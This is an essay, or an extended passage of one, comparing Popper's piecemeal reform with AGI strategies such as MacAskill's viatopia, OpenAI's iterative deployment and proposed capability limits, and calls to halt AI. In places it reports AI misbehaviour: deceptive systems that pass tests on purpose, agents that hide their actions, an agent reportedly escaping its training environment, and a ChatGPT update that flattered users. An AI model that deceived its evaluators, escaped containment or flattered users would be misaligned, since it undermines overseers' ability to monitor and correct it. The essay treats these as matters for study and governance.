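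A deceptive system would pass such tests on purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an important engineering problem that developers have to work on before and after they release a model. Developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI systems to detect deception. If they miss it, other defences, such as well-protected power grids and limits on what the system can access, may still contain the damage.

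Kapoor and Narayanan think the events of 2026 support this reply. The agents' behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they did. That is some evidence that warnings come early, but it covers only the agents that people caught. The essay's argument about gradual trust also still depends on companies' caution, which Kapoor and Narayanan now admit they overestimated. They still describe themselves as cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with what AI can do, if companies and governments make the right investments.

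## AI strategy with a destination or a waystation in view

Kapoor and Narayanan hope to deal with AI's dangers one at a time. William MacAskill, a British philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, expects too many dangers in too little time for that to work. In *Viatopia*, a short essay Forethought published in January 2026, he wrote that the speed and scale of the transition to superintelligence mean "we can't just muddle through". The phrase recalls Lindblom, but MacAskill names Popper as the thinker he disagrees with.

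The expectation of speed comes from an earlier paper, *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), which argued that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in about a decade. Governments took 23 years to get from the first atomic bombs in 1945 to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. At ten times the pace, they would have had a little over two years, while also having to cope with the contraceptive pill and communications satellites. MacAskill and Moorhouse foresee new weapons, AI-enabled autocracies, races for resources in space and digital beings that may deserve moral consideration arriving similarly close together. They doubt that people can leave all of this to later, more capable AI, since some decisions, such as who controls the first of those systems, will come before the systems exist to give advice.

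If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about slow diffusion, governments will have longer than this for most problems, though perhaps not for weapons.

### Against utopia and against repair alone

MacAskill argues against utopianism mostly from its record. From Plato's *Republic* onwards, writers have described ideal societies that later readers found appalling, and according to Forethought's essay, our own designs will probably fare no better. In a February interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill described how someone could repeat this mistake with AI by building a superintelligence that follows classical utilitarianism, or some other favourite moral theory, and handing the world over to it. Popper feared that planners would have to stop people changing their minds for generations, and a superintelligence with a fixed goal might do that without any planners.

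The other rival is protopianism, Kevin Kelly's word for steady improvement without an ideal end state. MacAskill equates it with Popper's piecemeal engineering and sees much merit in it, but thinks it cannot rank many huge problems that arrive together. He argues that protopians have no answer to whether governments should speed AI up to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. Alternatively, he says, they may sacrifice the long term for short-term gains.

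This is a little unfair to Popper, who did tell reformers to fight the greatest and most urgent evils first. He also let them keep a blueprint in mind, whereas MacAskill's protopian acts without any big picture. But Popper's ranking rule works best when reformers can see the evils they are comparing. It gives little help in weighing a disease that kills people now against a dictatorship that may never arise.

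### What a viatopia would contain

MacAskill's alternative is viatopia, an intermediate state of society from which people could reach a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. People can aim for viatopia without knowing the final destination, just as lost hikers can head for higher ground to get a better view before they know which way to go.

To say what the higher ground consists of, MacAskill borrows from Rawls. Rawls's primary goods are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. Societal primary goods would be the equivalent for a whole society. MacAskill suggests material abundance, scientific and technological capability, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, the ability to gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. Forethought's essay adds conditions that would help a society to steer:

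- a wide range of futures stays possible
- people can reflect on their values and want to do so
- public deliberation favours better arguments over time
- decision procedures help people get what they value
- these arrangements are stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them

MacAskill calls the list provisional, but he defines the concept more exactly in a footnote to the Effective Altruism Forum version, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026). A viatopia is a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

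If that outcome is worth 100, a society with a 60 per cent chance of reaching 90 and a 40 per cent chance of ending at 0 has an expected value of 54, so it qualifies. A society with an even chance of reaching 100 or going extinct also just qualifies, though it hardly fits "very low levels of catastrophic risk". MacAskill offers another version for people who doubt that value can be measured on such a scale. It requires a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of a terrible one. The society with an even chance of extinction fails that test, and this version seems closer to what the list describes.

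Viatopia matters only if a very good future is hard to reach. Brobin (2026), in *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, reports MacAskill's view that the best future is probably a very narrow target. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that if ending poverty, disease and dictatorship were enough, viatopia would not be very interesting, because we would probably reach it anyway. So he disagrees with Popper partly about what remains to be done once the worst evils have gone, which Popper would have left to individuals.

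### The long reflection

Viatopia grew out of the long reflection, an idea MacAskill had promoted with Toby Ord, another philosopher. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then spend a long time debating what a good future would be before doing anything it can't undo. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, quotes MacAskill suggesting in 2018 that ten billion people might debate for 10,000 years. By 2026 MacAskill thought the process might not take long, since superintelligent AI could do much of the thinking.

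Torges objects that reflection involves both learning and becoming, and that AI can greatly speed up only the learning. Learning means coming to more accurate beliefs, which people can take from a reliable adviser. Becoming means changing what one values. Suppose an AI system simulates a vengeful man and reports that he would give up revenge after years of thought. He would then know this about himself and still want revenge. On Torges's view, people can change their values only by living through the change, so a reflection lasting months would mean handing most of the decision to AI or to imagined future selves.

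If Torges is right, a real reflection could last for generations. It would be terrible if everyone had to wait that long for new medicines, but a society could use AI to treat cancer while putting off decisions such as who should own other star systems.

Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, which MacAskill wrote before the January essay, suggests how a reflection might start. The leading country could pause frontier AI development for one month, after which its leaders, with better information and better AI advice, would decide whether to extend the pause. They could keep extending it. A global convention could likewise draft a constitution that lasts a year and then renegotiate it. Both proposals are very close to Lindblom's serial policy-making, although their aim is far larger than anything Lindblom discussed.

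The same process can work in reverse. A world government that is secure for 10 years might use that time to secure itself for the next 20, and then use those 20 years to secure itself for 40 more. MacAskill calls this lock-in escape velocity.

The January essay promised later essays that would describe a viatopia concretely. Forethought's *William MacAskill* page, which lists his articles up to April 2026, includes no sequel by that name. Several articles cover parts of the subject, including a proposal for a global convention and a study of what an international AGI project should look like. *Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) argues that people can also shape the long-term future by influencing which values, institutions and distributions of power become locked in.

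### Fuller pictures of a destination

In March 2025 MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that the vision of a society shared with trillions of AI beings was "just a void". Several people have tried to describe part of such a society.

*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), by the head of the AI company Anthropic, is the best-known attempt to describe a world in which everything goes right. Dario Amodei gives plenty of detail because he thinks a concrete vision advances discussion more than a heavily hedged one. He suggests that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, defeating most infectious disease and cancer. He also hopes for much less mental illness, very fast growth in poor countries and a coalition of democracies that leads in AI. He is least sure how people will earn a living once AI can do nearly everything. Amodei dislikes it when AI leaders talk like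 prophets leading their people to salvation, and most of his essay reads like a list of concrete evils that AI might remove very quickly. Popper could have accepted much of that list. MacAskill objects that AGI would transform society, not just make the same world richer and healthier.

Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) starts where Amodei's essay stops. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, assumes that humanity has already solved its practical problems, including safety and government, and asks what people would do all day. Machines would do the paid work, and they might also make much unpaid activity pointless. People have less reason to exercise if a pill keeps them just as fit, or to raise a child themselves if a robot does it better. Bostrom looks for what could still make such a life good, and finds pleasure, rich experience, activities that people enjoy for their own sake, and purposes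 they set themselves or inherit from a culture. MacAskill finds the discussion interesting but thinks it answers only one part of the problem. A government could not work out from the book what to do next year.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, says more about how people with different aims could get there together. In what he calls Paretopia, AI creates so much wealth that cooperating is worth far more than fighting over shares. Suppose a country has 10 units of a world economy of 100. If the economy grows a thousandfold, even a 1 per cent share is worth 1,000 units. Most people would care much more about getting from 10 units to 1,000 than about doubling that share to get 2,000. The argument is weaker for rulers who want power over others, since power depends on relative shares.

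Newer statements say more about distribution and choice. In "The Gentle Singularity" (June 2025), OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted companies to solve alignment first, and then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. He didn't say who would enforce this. In *Principles for a New Utopianism* (2026), Cave, a Cambridge academic writing for Google DeepMind's institute, argues that averting apocalypse is not enough. Cave calls for a pragmatic, humble and hopeful utopianism that learns from the disasters of the twentieth century, and wants people to decide which transformations they want from AGI. MacAskill would put off many such decisions until people are better placed to make them.

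### Whether to slow AI down

A forum commenter named Simon pointed out that protopians probably want the societal primary goods too, and asked MacAskill for examples of actions on which the two approaches differ. Slowing AI down is the obvious candidate.

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths, so that delaying it by a year would result in 30 million more deaths. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would still prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.37 percentage points. A reformer who counts only the living should therefore accept a delay that lowers the risk by 1 point and refuse one that lowers it by 0.1. Someone who also counts the loss of all later generations might accept both. The two disagree about small reductions in risk, but both would treat a large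 enough danger as urgent. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed MacAskill for 80,000 Hours, made much the same point, saying that an AI that might soon kill everyone is a near-term problem too.

Considering only the interests of people now alive can also favour taking enormous risks. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his simplest model, people now alive have about 40 years left on average, and a superintelligence that conquered ageing would give them about 1,400. Launching it raises their life expectancy unless the risk of catastrophe exceeds about 97 per cent, because even a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42 years. Bostrom adds many complications to this model and expressly leaves out the impersonal view that would give priority to humanity's survival. The Swedish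 mathematical statistician Olle Häggström nonetheless reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing ahead, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances.

For many settings of his models, Bostrom would move quickly and then pause briefly near the end. MacAskill's timetable is similar. He told 80,000 Hours that he opposes banning new training runs now, because less scrupulous companies would catch up with the leaders while everyone kept stockpiling chips. Whoever then broke the ban could advance faster than before. He wants to slow down when AI begins to automate AI research, because by then AI can help with safety work and governments should be more alert.

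A protopian could accept all of these forecasts about companies and chips, and someone who shares MacAskill's goal could reject them. Tristan Katz, another commenter on MacAskill's essay, thought the priority must be to delay superintelligence until people can make it safe. The clearest difference is over how long a pause should last. More of Bostrom's patients die with each extra month, whereas MacAskill would extend the pause for as long as people needed to think.

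### Whether to permit an irreversible allocation of power

Suppose a government asks for permanent control of all powerful AI so that nobody else can use it to build a biological weapon. The danger is concrete, so a reformer who only tackled the most urgent problem might agree. MacAskill would refuse. He told 80,000 Hours that any single ruler probably has the wrong moral views, that people who reach absolute power tend to be worse than average, and that nobody would be left to argue with them. He acknowledged that many people who worry about existential risk favour concentrating power, and said their view was not insane.

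Popper would also have refused, because nobody could vote such a government out. On this proposal, viatopia leads to the same conclusion as Popper's view and a different one from the bare protopianism that MacAskill describes.

The two approaches differ more clearly over a hypothetical treaty that gives other star systems permanently to whichever company reaches them first. Nobody is suffering from the present lack of owners, and the company would not be ruling anyone yet, so a programme of repair has no reason to address the treaty. Under a viatopian strategy, it would be among the most urgent matters, because it could close off most of the futures that people might later prefer.

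The January essay did not mention concentrated power, as David Mathers complained in the comments on MacAskill's post. By February, MacAskill was putting the distribution of power first among his questions. Forethought had also just published a design for an international AGI project, which some readers thought an ideal set-up for a power grab. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), MacAskill admitted a "huge tension" but thought a project run by the United States alone would be worse. If five democracies each independently had a 20 per cent chance of turning authoritarian, all five would do so in about 1 case in 3,000. The chances would not be fully independent, because AI that made a coup easier in one country could make it easier in the others.

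Viatopia also needs some permanence, since its institutions are supposed to resist being overturned. MacAskill and Wiblin compare this to the American Constitutional Convention of 1787, which settled procedures and left most decisions to later generations. But people who set out to settle only procedures may settle much more. The delegates also protected the slave trade from any amendment before 1808 and gave every state equal votes in the Senate, which no amendment can take away from a state without its consent.

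### Ranking a present harm against a lost option

Suppose a government has $10 billion to spend. It could save two million people through malaria prevention, at $5,000 per life, or fund a system for tracking AI chips that would lower the chance of a permanent worldwide dictatorship by a tenth of a percentage point.

Popper's rule favours the malaria programme, because the children are ill now and officials can check whether the nets work. Viatopia gives the chip system much more weight than Popper's rule does. Cutting the risk of dictatorship by a tenth of a percentage point is equivalent, in expectation, to sparing 8.2 million living people from it, plus everyone born under it later. Whether that outweighs two million deaths depends on how bad the dictatorship would be and how much people not yet born count. The two approaches could well give opposite advice in this case.

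But viatopia's list doesn't provide the ranking either. It includes abundance and safety but not how much of one to give up for the other, which is the same choice MacAskill says protopianism can't settle. His formal definition does provide a ranking, because it favors whatever most raises the expected value of the future. To use it, the government would have to know whether the chip system lowers the risk by a tenth of a point or a thousandth, and Narayanan and Kapoor distrust that kind of estimate.

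### Neutrality and disagreement

MacAskill wants viatopia to appeal to people with many different moral views. Some items on his list do, since avoiding nuclear war is compatible with almost everyone's ideal. But a community that wants to live simply may not welcome greater technological capability, and a believer who thinks scripture has settled the important questions may see an invitation to reflect on values as a temptation. The philosopher Thomas Nagel raised a similar objection to Rawls's primary goods in 1973, arguing that they help with some ways of life more than others. The list best suits people who think their own values might be wrong. MacAskill could defend that attitude as the right one, but he would then be taking a side among the moral views he wants viatopia to appeal to.

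A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected to the word "we". The reader wrote that people who cannot agree on anything important will not agree on where to go, so hoping for consensus is itself utopian. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, objected more specifically in a comment on MacAskill's post that people disagree about which arguments are better, so they will also disagree about whether a deliberation is letting the better arguments win.

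MacAskill's best reply is that viatopia may not need agreement. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he put more hope in compromise. People who care mainly about the Earth could keep it as they like, while utilitarians who want as many happy lives as possible settle distant star systems. Each side might get over 99 per cent of what it wanted. Compromise works much less well when two groups both want all the distant stars. It also rewards threats. If vegetarians pay farmers to close factory farms, someone can plan a crueller farm to be paid for not opening it. MacAskill called such extortion his biggest worry about the approach.

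Mathers asked why anyone who is bad at describing utopia should be better at describing viatopia. The question is easy to answer when the aim is to avoid war and catastrophe, because people have long experience of both and nearly every plan requires avoiding them. It is harder to answer when the aim is to write a constitution for a world with superintelligence, because Gaus's doubts about describing an ideal apply just as much to an unfamiliar waystation.

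### Letting markets steer

Simon also suggested that governments might not need a new design. They could prevent any company from monopolising superintelligence, tax activities that harm third parties, and let a good future emerge from trade. He cited two theorems of welfare economics that he said suggest markets without failures maximise social welfare.

Ord replied that the theorems are weaker than that. The first is that such markets reach an outcome in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. A world with one extremely rich person and eight billion miserable ones can meet that condition. The second is that markets can reach any efficient outcome, including the best, if somebody first redistributes wealth in the right way, and the redistribution may account for most of the benefit. Simon agreed that redistribution was important, but thought existing taxes and transfers might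 grow along with the economy.

That may be right for people who are alive and can vote. Future generations can't bid, and digital minds may belong to somebody else. People also can't trade until property rights are settled, so governments would still have to decide who owns the first superintelligences and the resources of space.

Another commenter, Ebenezer Dukakis, preferred competition between whole societies. People who were nearly indifferent between two city-states could accept a stipend to let a coin toss decide where they live, and researchers could then measure which place made them happier. Popper would probably have approved of the experiment, but it would take years to produce results, and MacAskill's argument starts from the fear that we won't have that much time.

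## Is building artificial general intelligence a utopian project?

MacAskill's fear of running out of time takes for granted that companies will go on trying to build AGI. That pursuit may itself be utopian engineering in Popper's sense. His account of the utopian engineer supplies most of a checklist:

1. The project changes the whole of society.
2. Its consequences go beyond what anyone now knows.
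3. A few people make the decisions.
4. Its supporters justify present costs by a distant good.
5. They grow more attached to it as they invest more in it.

Popper warned that planners who change their ideal halfway may find their sacrifices wasted, which gives them a strong motive not to change it, though he did not list this attachment to the ideal separately.

### The checklist applied to AGI

AI companies openly expect far-reaching changes. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) predicted that AI will let people do far more than steam engines or electricity did. About six weeks later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the company the goal of providing "everyone on Earth" with a personal AGI. They also compared AI with electricity reaching rural America. The comparison helps their case because it shows that a technology can transform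 nearly everything through steps that make sense separately. In the mid-1930s only about one American farm in ten had electricity. The lines went up district by district, and each was worth having even if the next district never got one.

OpenAI also admits how little anyone knows about the consequences. Altman wrote that the behaviour of AI systems will become "increasingly difficult to predict" as the technology advances. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an AI agent got out of the closed environment in which it was training, and that in September the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models. But developers have also been too pessimistic. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for almost nine months for fear of what people would do with it, and Altman now calls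 that worry misplaced. Ignorance counts against a project mainly when a mistake could be too large to correct, which may be true of superintelligence but was not true of GPT-2.

A few AI companies decide what to build. In a 2023 statement on governing superintelligence, OpenAI said that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds of AI systems, but admitted that it did not know how to design a mechanism for this. It then gave ten teams $100,000 each to experiment. In 2026 Altman still wanted democratic processes for the key decisions and still described no mechanism. Unlike Popper's planners, who needed enough central power to silence objections, AI companies have rivals, customers who can leave and critics who publish freely, although those critics cannot vote the project down.

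The companies do justify present sacrifices by a distant good. Altman explains some decisions that look odd, such as "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small", by a belief in future prosperity for everyone. But investors volunteered for most of that cost, and Popper was worried about generations who had no choice. Some harms do fall on people who never agreed to them, such as people near data centres whose electricity bills go up, and everyone else if an experiment gets out of control. A more useful test is whether each step would be worth taking if the rest of the plan never happened. A chatbot that helps someone understand a medical bill passes, but a data centre that can pay for itself only if AGI arrives does not.

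In November 2025, Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, when its revenue was running at about $20 billion a year. A company with obligations like these has strong reasons to keep going, but people also become attached to expensive projects that aren't utopian. Britain and France kept paying for Concorde, which was never expected to bring about a new society, long after officials doubted that it would make money.

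Some evidence suggests that AI companies can still stop, at least briefly. OpenAI says that its September pause had "a real competitive cost". *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic is delaying the main training of its next models by at least six weeks to make them safer. But a six-week delay is only a mild test of whether anyone could give the project up.

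### Gebru and Torres on where the goal came from

Some critics call AGI utopian in a more literal sense, arguing that the people who want it took the goal from movements that dreamed of perfecting humanity. "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, traces the goal to early twentieth-century eugenics. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded, has a web page about the paper, also called *The TESCREAL Bundle*, where it mocks chief executives who promise that AGI will bring utopia "any day now" for seven trillion dollars.

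TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements and beliefs: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Their adherents may want to enhance humans with technology, expect superhuman AI, hope to spread through space, or try to do the most good over the very long run.

Transhumanism has historical links to both eugenics and the companies building AGI. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. People from transhumanist circles later helped to found and fund the first companies devoted to AGI. Two of DeepMind's founders, for example, met their early investor Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit of 2010. Gebru and Torres conclude that the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build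 AGI. They argue that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, and that the builders talk about safety and benefiting humanity to avoid accountability.

Showing where an idea came from does not refute it. Ronald Fisher, the statistician who made the case for random allocation in experiments, was a committed eugenicist, but his eugenics did not make the streptomycin trial that used random allocation any less sound. Many engineers want AGI because they hope to cure diseases or get rich, and have never read a transhumanist. The history can suggest where to look for problems, but Gebru and Torres need evidence about today's people and systems to show that the old attitudes survive and do harm.

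Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, objects that the label also lumps together people who disagree. It covers both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to pause AI research indefinitely because he expects AGI to wipe out humanity, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delaying AI causes deaths. Brennan grants that the two share assumptions that outsiders easily miss, such as that AI will do much to determine humanity's future. But Brennan thinks Torres's real dispute with longtermists is about facts. Whether people worry more about AI than about climate change depends on whether they believe AI might cause human extinction within thirty years.

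Gebru and Torres have another argument that does not depend on history. Engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it, but nobody can list those conditions for a system that is supposed to do anything anywhere. Gebru and Torres therefore urge researchers to work on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols.

Gebru's earlier work shows the advantage of a narrow task. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. The programs were wrong for up to 35 per cent of darker-skinned women and less than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men. The task was narrow enough for them to measure the failure, and the companies then reduced it. A narrow task can still cause harm, but the harm is easier to find, which was Popper's reason for altering one institution at a time.

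### Blili-Hamelin and colleagues on AGI as a guiding goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

- **Illusion of consensus:** people use the same word and wrongly assume that they share a goal.
- **Supercharging bad science:** vague concepts make claims hard to refute, as when researchers credit a model with "imagination".
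- **Presuming value-neutrality:** researchers treat a choice about what is worth building as purely technical.
- **Goal lottery:** money, fashion or luck decides which goals people adopt.
- **Generality debt:** developers put off deciding what a system is for, on the grounds that it will be able to do anything.
- **Normalised exclusion:** experts in other fields, and the communities that AI affects, get little say.

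There is no consensus on what counts as AGI, and the proposed tests would pick out quite different machines. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) compares several. One, which Mustafa Suleyman proposed with a co-author, is to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Another, from the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, is to go into an average American home and make coffee. A share-trading program might pass the first test and fail the second, and a good domestic robot might do the reverse. The 2025 paper also cites press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Choosing among these definitions means deciding what kind of work matters, and so far companies have mostly made that choice.

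Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to name specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and include more people in setting them. For instance, computing power could go to a wider range of projects. Their position is close to that of Popper, who expected people to agree on evils more easily than on ideals, and AGI looks like an ideal on which people only seem to agree.

A supporter of AGI could answer that researchers should define it better. A group at Google DeepMind tried this in 2023, proposing levels of AGI modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that such work may avoid some of the traps, but they reply that people usually want AGI as a guiding goal because they want one large unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. They also doubt that any definition could remove the hype around the word.

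If the field must have an overarching goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That is no more specific than AGI, and OpenAI would say it already has this goal. Companies that openly pursue AGI have also built general models that do difficult mathematics and programming, so the complaint about vagueness has lost some force as engineering advice, though their success does not settle who should choose the goal.

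### Releasing systems step by step

Developers can reply that they already work much as Popper recommended. OpenAI calls its method iterative deployment, which means releasing increasingly capable systems and learning from how people use each one. Altman considers this method one of the most important things the company has worked out, and traces it to the mistaken worry about GPT-2. He says, "We will not get everything right, but we will learn quickly and course-correct."

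AI companies sometimes work piecemeal, correcting mistakes as they appear. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and withdrew it within days after people complained. Popper would not have objected to the company's ambition to build artificial general intelligence either, since he allowed piecemeal reformers to keep an ideal in mind.

But the Fabians were gradual too, and they always intended to go further than gasworks. Small steps are piecemeal in Popper's sense only if what people learn along the way can change their goal. OpenAI has learned from its releases how to make chatbots less flattering and harder to misuse, but it is hard to think of anything it could have learned from them that would have made it give up AGI.

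The releases are also poor experiments. By one estimate, ChatGPT had 100 million users about two months after its launch in November 2022, so researchers soon had few comparable non-users to study. Italy's data protection authority blocked the service for about four weeks in 2023, which gave economists a rare comparison. Rival companies were also releasing models, which made it even harder to tell which product had caused which change.

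Society learns even less from public releases about systems that a company uses internally. Altman and Pachocki list an automated AI researcher among OpenAI's main goals, and think AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. They expect this kind of work to determine the pace of progress within a few years. In April, Altman had written that society and technology adapt to each other and that this "requires time". If the automated researcher succeeds, society will have less time to adjust to each release before the next.

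Gradual release therefore helps mostly with faults that users notice and a company can correct by withdrawing the release, but it does much less to make the whole project piecemeal.

### A proposal for agreed limits

In November 2026 OpenAI went some way towards making the aim itself conditional. *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman signed with the company's president, Greg Brockman, gives human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender that control. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system might be dangerous, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

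Under one proposal, AI companies would agree on limits that can loosen as safety techniques improve and as people's own abilities grow. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether developers can still reliably monitor what a model is doing.

To measure capability, Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a passage and gives each word that actually comes next a probability of 1 in 4. Its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each of those words a probability of 1 in 2 would score 2. (If the probabilities vary, perplexity is 1 divided by their geometric mean.)

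Faisal notes that Pachocki, who proposed the measure, admits that it is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture what models gain by reasoning before they answer. OpenAI calculated its published scores on its own private code, so outsiders cannot check them. Perplexity is also an odd way to measure how far a model is from human ability. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that humans are worse at predicting the next word than even fairly small language models, which were far from superintelligent. The companies would need other evidence to decide which score is too far beyond human ability.

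The proposal leaves out a first limit, a timetable, who would check that companies complied, and what would happen to one that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the post, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is nearly true at present, because a limit without a number rules nothing out. But if companies filled in the numbers and let somebody else judge their safeguards, the change would be substantial, because they would have committed in advance to stop if they lost the ability to monitor a model.

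### Reach without a blueprint

OpenAI says much less about the society that would follow. In 2023 it expected a world much better "than what we can imagine today". Three years later Altman still found it difficult to imagine how much people would flourish, and suggested that governments "may need to consider new economic models" without saying which. Brennan observes that people labelled TESCREAL usually have a very concrete vision, with colonies among the stars and new kinds of minds. OpenAI's published principles and plan include no steps towards anything like that.

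Popper's utopian engineer works from a blueprint. OpenAI has none, so strictly speaking it is not engaged in utopian engineering. Without a blueprint, nobody has to keep an ideal fixed for generations or mould people to fit a design.

Popper's argument about knowledge, though, applies even more strongly when there is no blueprint. Critics can study a blueprint and point out, for example, that it provides hospitals but no nurses. They can't find such mistakes in a world that its promoters say they cannot imagine, and they will have trouble showing later that the promise has failed. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that a vague goal is useful to people who want power and money, because they can project onto AGI whatever utopian or dystopian features support their request.

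The early Bolsheviks also attempted sweeping change without a blueprint, but they had a state to enforce it. AGI's developers are attempting change of comparable scope, but so far they have no such power. Popper's warnings about scale and ignorance therefore apply well to them, while his warnings about rulers who must protect an ideal from criticism mostly do not.

### Whether halting AI is utopian too

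People who want to stop AGI face a similar charge. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue against nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in very few hands, partly because enforcing it would require increasingly draconian measures. Suppose governments ban models above a certain capability level. Training one costs $100 million today, and the cost falls by two-thirds each year. After six years, training the same model costs about $137,000, and inspectors who started out watching a few dozen companies have to watch many thousands of businesses.

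Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one, and Brennan can't see how anyone would enforce it without threatening military action. Torres has also called for an end to economic growth and for slowing or halting technological innovation. Brennan replies that for most of history only half of children lived to 15, compared with 96 per cent today, and complains that Torres gives few details of the society that would replace ours. Brennan allows that Torres may have overstated these views. Carrying them out literally would change the whole of society, with consequences nobody can foresee, and would require large sacrifices now to avoid a catastrophe later.

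A halt to AGI alone is much narrower. Its supporters can say that it would stop one dangerous activity without redesigning society, and that people can support it without agreeing on what a good society would be. Governments took a similar approach in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, agreeing to cut back the chlorofluorocarbons that were destroying the ozone layer. People kept their refrigerators, which now used other chemicals. When emissions of one banned gas rose unexpectedly after 2012, scientists sampled the air and traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

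Nobody can detect a training run by sampling the air, and there may be no substitute for what AGI would do. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a less encouraging precedent. It had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. Large AI training runs are easier to find than germ laboratories because they need a lot of electricity and thousands of specialised chips, which very few manufacturers make. They become harder to find as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer chips and less electricity.

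So the length of the halt matters a great deal. A two-year ban on the biggest training runs would affect a handful of companies, and governments could lift it if it proved a mistake. To keep a permanent ban effective, they would have to lower the permitted amount of computing power repeatedly, until they were policing ordinary data centres. Altman and Brockman's limits would face the same difficulty, since a company that never signed the agreement could pass each threshold more cheaply every year.

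## Who decides what counts as an evil

Supporters of a halt to AGI say that people can back it without agreeing on what a good society would be. Popper claimed much the same for piecemeal reform in general, since he thought people agree more readily on evils than on ideals. But somebody has to decide that a condition is an evil, and that it matters more than other evils that also need money and attention. Popper and Lindblom can each be read in two ways on who should decide this.

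Take a town with lead water pipes. On a technocratic reading, the evil is a fact that doctors can establish with blood tests, and engineers then look for the best way to remove it. On a political reading, even after the blood tests, the residents still have to decide whether the pipes come before the leaking school roof and who should pay, and they do this by arguing, voting and bargaining.

### Popper's engineers and Popper's citizens

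Popper's vocabulary supports the technocratic reading. He calls his reformers engineers and technologists, and in passages that Cornelissen quotes from *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, they judge an institution by how efficiently and simply it serves a given end. Popper even called the danger that state planning might destroy freedom "merely a problem of social technology".

But Popper limited the engineer's expertise to working out what a measure would do. An engineer who demands that it be adopted does so as a citizen. Popper thought that no fact could settle what people ought to want. Equality before the law, for instance, is a demand that people make, whether or not they are born equal. He opened *The Open Society and Its Enemies* with a remark by the Athenian statesman Pericles that only a few may originate a policy but "we are all able to judge it". He also defined democracy by whether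 people can remove their rulers without bloodshed. In the 1940 lecture that leontrolski reprints, he said that those who suffer "can judge for themselves".

Critics have found Popper's engineer more convincing than his citizen. Wilkie's *Open Nationalism* (2009) compares Popper's idea of reason with the one the conservative philosopher Michael Oakeshott attacked. Oakeshott distinguished technical knowledge, which people can write down as rules, from practical knowledge, which they pick up by working alongside someone who already has it. He complained that rationalists recognise only the technical kind. Wilkie thinks this description largely fits Popper, though mainly as a philosopher of science. In politics, the worry would be that an experienced midwife can tell a maternity ward is going wrong long before she can state a testable claim.

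According to Cornelissen, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected from the left that applying the methods of science to politics already expresses a preference for technical control. Habermas argued that Popper cannot justify this preference scientifically, because Popper says that science cannot establish values, and so the choice of ends becomes a decision without rational grounds. Popper admitted that nobody can prove the case for being reasonable to someone who won't listen to reasons, but he thought people could still argue usefully about ends by considering the consequences of each choice and seeking compromises.

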